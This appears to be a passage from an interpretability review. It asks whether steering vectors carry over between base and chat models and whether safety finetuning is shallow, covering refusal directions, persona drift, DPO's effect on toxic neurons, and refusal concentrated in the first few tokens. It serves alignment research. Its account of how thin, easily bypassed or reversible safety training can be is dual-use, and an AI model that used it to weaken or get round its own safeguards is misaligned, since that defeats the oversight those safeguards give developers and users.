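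Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more overlap in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, matching each request with an answerable or harmless version on the same topic. The peak similarity between the two refusal directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The closer matching may partly explain why these numbers are higher than some of Joad and colleagues', since differences in topic between datasets also affect the vectors.

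A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. A similar asymmetry could explain the difference between backward and forward transfer. LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals look more like knowledge refusals, while chat models learn to refuse on safety grounds. If base vectors mostly capture "I don't know how", they might do little in a chat model, even though the chat model's safety vector works in the base model. This is only an analogy, because Son and colleagues tested classifiers within single finetuned models, not steering between a base model and its chat version.

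Du and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "I'm unable to" as well as "I will not", so a reply that begins "I don't know" counts as a refusal even if it doesn't object to the request. The counts therefore can't show whether the base vector's 85 per cent refusal rate on the finetuned Tülu model consists of safety refusals or claims not to understand. Sorting the replies by type would show which it is.

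## Whether shared directions show that safety finetuning is shallow

People sometimes take transfer as evidence that safety finetuning is shallow, which can mean that it adds few new representations, that it changes little of the model's computation or output, or that it is easy to undo. One of these can be true without the others. For example, if finetuning only connected an existing representation of harm to existing refusal behavior, it would add no new representation, but it could still change almost every answer to a harmful request and be hard to reverse.

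The argument from transfer moves from one meaning to the next:

1. Steering vectors from the base model work in the chat model.
2. The chat model's representation of the behaviour therefore existed before finetuning.
3. Finetuning therefore changed only how the model uses that representation.
4. The change is therefore small and fragile.

### Which behaviours the argument covers

The premise that base and chat models share directions holds for truthfulness, and the Llama 2 experiment supports it for multiple-choice answers. But base vectors usually work poorly for refusal, the behaviour that safety finetuning targets most directly.

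Safety finetuning may never have targeted many of the behaviours in the Llama 2 experiment. One is myopia, a preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones. Meta's annotators compared answers for helpfulness and safety, and probably few of those comparisons depended on this preference. If training never targeted myopia, a base model's myopia vector should still work in the chat model, however much training changed the response to harmful requests. The same goes for coordination with other AIs, and probably for judging whether a city is in France. Sycophancy is less clear, because annotators may prefer answers that agree with them.

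So transfer looks strongest for the behaviours that safety finetuning was least likely to change. This isn't conclusive, because the test formats differed too. A cleaner test would be to finetune one base model twice, with and without preference data about myopia, and apply the base model's myopia vector to both finetuned models. If the vector worked equally well in both, even direct training on a behaviour would have left the direction usable.

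### Whether the representation came first

A working steering vector from the base model is computed from that model's activations, so those activations already differed along its direction before finetuning. Base and chat models seem to share much of their activation structure. A 2024 experiment tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also worked on the chat versions, except on a small share of unusually large activations. Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, where finetuning had changed the weights unusually much.

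*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* showed that instruction-following vectors also transfer from chat models to base models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) found partial transfer for vectors trained to improve mathematics. Base vectors gave instruct models 55 to 94 per cent of the gain from their own vectors, but instruct vectors gave base models only 28 to 38 per cent.

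A shared direction can still mean different things in the two models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had chat models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard or ghost. They computed the axis by subtracting the average role-playing activation from the default assistant's average activation. In chat models, steering away from the assistant end of this axis makes the model more likely to take on another identity.

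Lu and colleagues then added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base versions and had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more about supportive professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less about religious or spiritual purposes. They also described themselves more often as friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, and that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

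In Gemma, the main dimensions along which the roles vary were also nearly identical in the base and chat models. But both models read the same answers, which the chat model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text. A base model that reads a pirate's monologue will probably represent a pirate, whether or not it would write such a monologue unprompted.

### Assistant behaviour from vectors alone

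*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* makes a base model act as an assistant using only steering vectors. The paper leaves the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base frozen and adds one or three vectors at each of its 36 layers. It trains the vectors by gradient descent to make example conversations more probable, using 100 to 20,000 conversations per run, whereas CAA computes them as average differences. Even the largest set contains only about 276,000 numbers, compared with about 4 billion in the model. With the vectors added, the model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and often ended its turns properly. On a small test it came close to the official chat version.

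The author devised the test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 25 tasks, and the scores didn't entirely match the author's own impression of which vectors worked best. The model had the most trouble ending its turns. With one of the better sets of vectors, it typically began inventing further turns of the conversation after six to eight exchanges. The grades covered instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and ending turns, but not refusal, so the result is about general assistant behaviour rather than safety finetuning. Earlier Qwen models were pretrained partly on instruction data. If Qwen3 was too, the base model had already had some training as an assistant.

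A trained vector can also contain information that the base model lacked. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer on each of 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 models, most of them already instruction-tuned. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small update to each weight matrix. They conclude, however, that the models already had the abilities and needed only a constant vector added at each layer.

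But Gröger and colleagues also trained the models on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up lookup table of words, which no model could have learned in pretraining. The trained vectors matched LoRA on these too, so the vectors must have supplied the table. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs outside its training data. The Qwen3 assistant vectors probably meet this criterion, because the author tested them on separately written conversations.

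Even then, the experiment shows that a small change is enough to produce an assistant, but it doesn't show that ordinary post-training makes only a small change. The trained vectors were far smaller than the model's activations, which the author took as a sign that post-training works quite differently.

### An old direction with a new effect

Even if finetuning changes only how a model uses a representation, that change can be substantial. Ward and colleagues provide the best test, although their model was finetuned for reasoning, not safety. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek finetuned on reasoning text from a larger model. Models like this often *backtrack*, meaning they write something like "Wait", abandon their current approach and try another.

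The reasoning model worked through 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these same solutions and computed a vector from each:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar a_{\text{overall}}$$

The first term is the average activation shortly before the model backtracks, and the second is the average over the whole set of solutions. The best place to measure was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The vectors worked best at about layer 10. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and their effects were:

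| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking, by a similar amount |

The reasoning model's own vector also fails to make the base model backtrack, so a poor vector can't explain the failure. The difference between the two models must lie in how their later layers use the direction, as in the earlier toy example with two read-outs. The base vector doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait" or "but" at the output, so the reasoning model's later layers have to turn it into backtracking. Random noise and vectors for other reasoning steps, such as deduction, had smaller effects.

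Finetuning therefore produced a new behaviour, backtracking, by reusing a direction the base model already had. Ward and colleagues cite evidence that backtracking accounts for a substantial part of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models. So the fact that a representation already existed doesn't show that finetuning made only a small change.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o classified about 63 per cent of sentences with these keywords as backtracking without steering, but only about 48 per cent under strong steering. The researchers' own reading accepted about 83 per cent of keyword matches. A base model may also write too little step-by-step reasoning to backtrack from. A fairer test would have the base model continue a half-finished solution by the reasoning model.

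It is also unclear what the direction represents. It is active in much of the reasoning model's text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals and represents something more abstract. Before finetuning, it may therefore have represented something closer to doubt than to backtracking.

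Ward and colleagues' result may not hold for all finetuning either, because they studied only one distilled model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning and models distilled from another model's reasoning learn "fundamentally different things". Base models also already refuse some requests, and chat vectors can make them refuse more, so safety finetuning may have strengthened an existing behaviour, whereas reasoning finetuning seems to have created one.

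### Small changes to the weights

Finetuning can change behaviour a great deal while barely changing the weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, an old and small model, less toxic. Unlike myopia in Llama 2, toxicity was the explicit target of the training. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

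Lee and colleagues identified 128 vectors in the model's weights that promote toxic words. Each belongs to a neuron that adds it to the residual stream when active. Training left these vectors almost unchanged, but the neurons activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the region that triggers them.

Suppose a neuron activates when the dot product of its input weights and the residual stream is above zero, and the product is 0.5 for some prompt. If a thousand earlier changes each lower the product by 0.001, it falls to −0.5 and the neuron stays off, although each change is too small to notice. The model still has the means of producing toxic text but has learned to bypass them.

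A follow-up co-authored by Lee found that bypassing these neurons explained only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT2-medium and three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They then set just the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-training activations, which produced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the full reduction.

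The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, so much of the change cancelled out and the overall reduction was the net effect. Yang and colleagues confirm that the weights hardly change and that the toxic vectors remain. But a change spread across the whole network doesn't fit well with the idea that finetuning altered only one small part of the computation.

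### How far into an answer the change reaches

One can also measure shallowness in the model's output. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every token of the answer they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the KL divergence:

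$$D = \sum_t P_{\text{chat}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(t)}{P_{\text{base}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. If the chat model gave them 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gave them 0.5 and 0.5, it would be about 0.005.

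In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues also found that the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, and much of what it lacked was the tendency to start one.

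This is good evidence that, in one sense, finetuning changed little of the output. But the measurement uses harmful answers, which the chat model would rarely write. When the model writes its own answer, a different opening usually leads to a completely different reply, so a difference in only a few tokens can still change most of what a user sees.

Later work suggests that the pattern depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as differing from their base models almost only in the first few tokens. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged form, measuring how strongly training suppressed the unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer. Averaged over three models, the measure was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged form.

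*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that they diverge from the base model throughout the answer much more on safety data than on general data, where the divergence is low. The low divergence on general data matters because a model that has learned to reason before answering may differ from its base model at every token for reasons unrelated to safety. In *ShallowDefend*, for example, even the comparison model without safety alignment stayed far from the base model throughout, because, like the safety-aligned model, it assesses a request before answering.

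A small difference in output also doesn't imply a small difference inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly when the tokens were inserted later in the response. So the model can represent harm more clearly late in an answer, where Qi and colleagues found that finetuning had changed the output least.

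### Whether the change is easy to undo

None of the transfer experiments tests how easily someone could undo safety finetuning, because steering doesn't change the model's weights. To test whether transfer predicts fragility, researchers would have to train chat models further on harmless, unrelated data and check whether the behaviours with the best transfer are also the fastest to revert to those of the base model. If a base vector works because finetuning never changed the behaviour, further training would have no change to reverse.

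Lu and colleagues did find a kind of fragility in ordinary conversations. Their chat models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. Their evidence is the drift, which would support this conclusion just as strongly if the axis had no counterpart in the base model.
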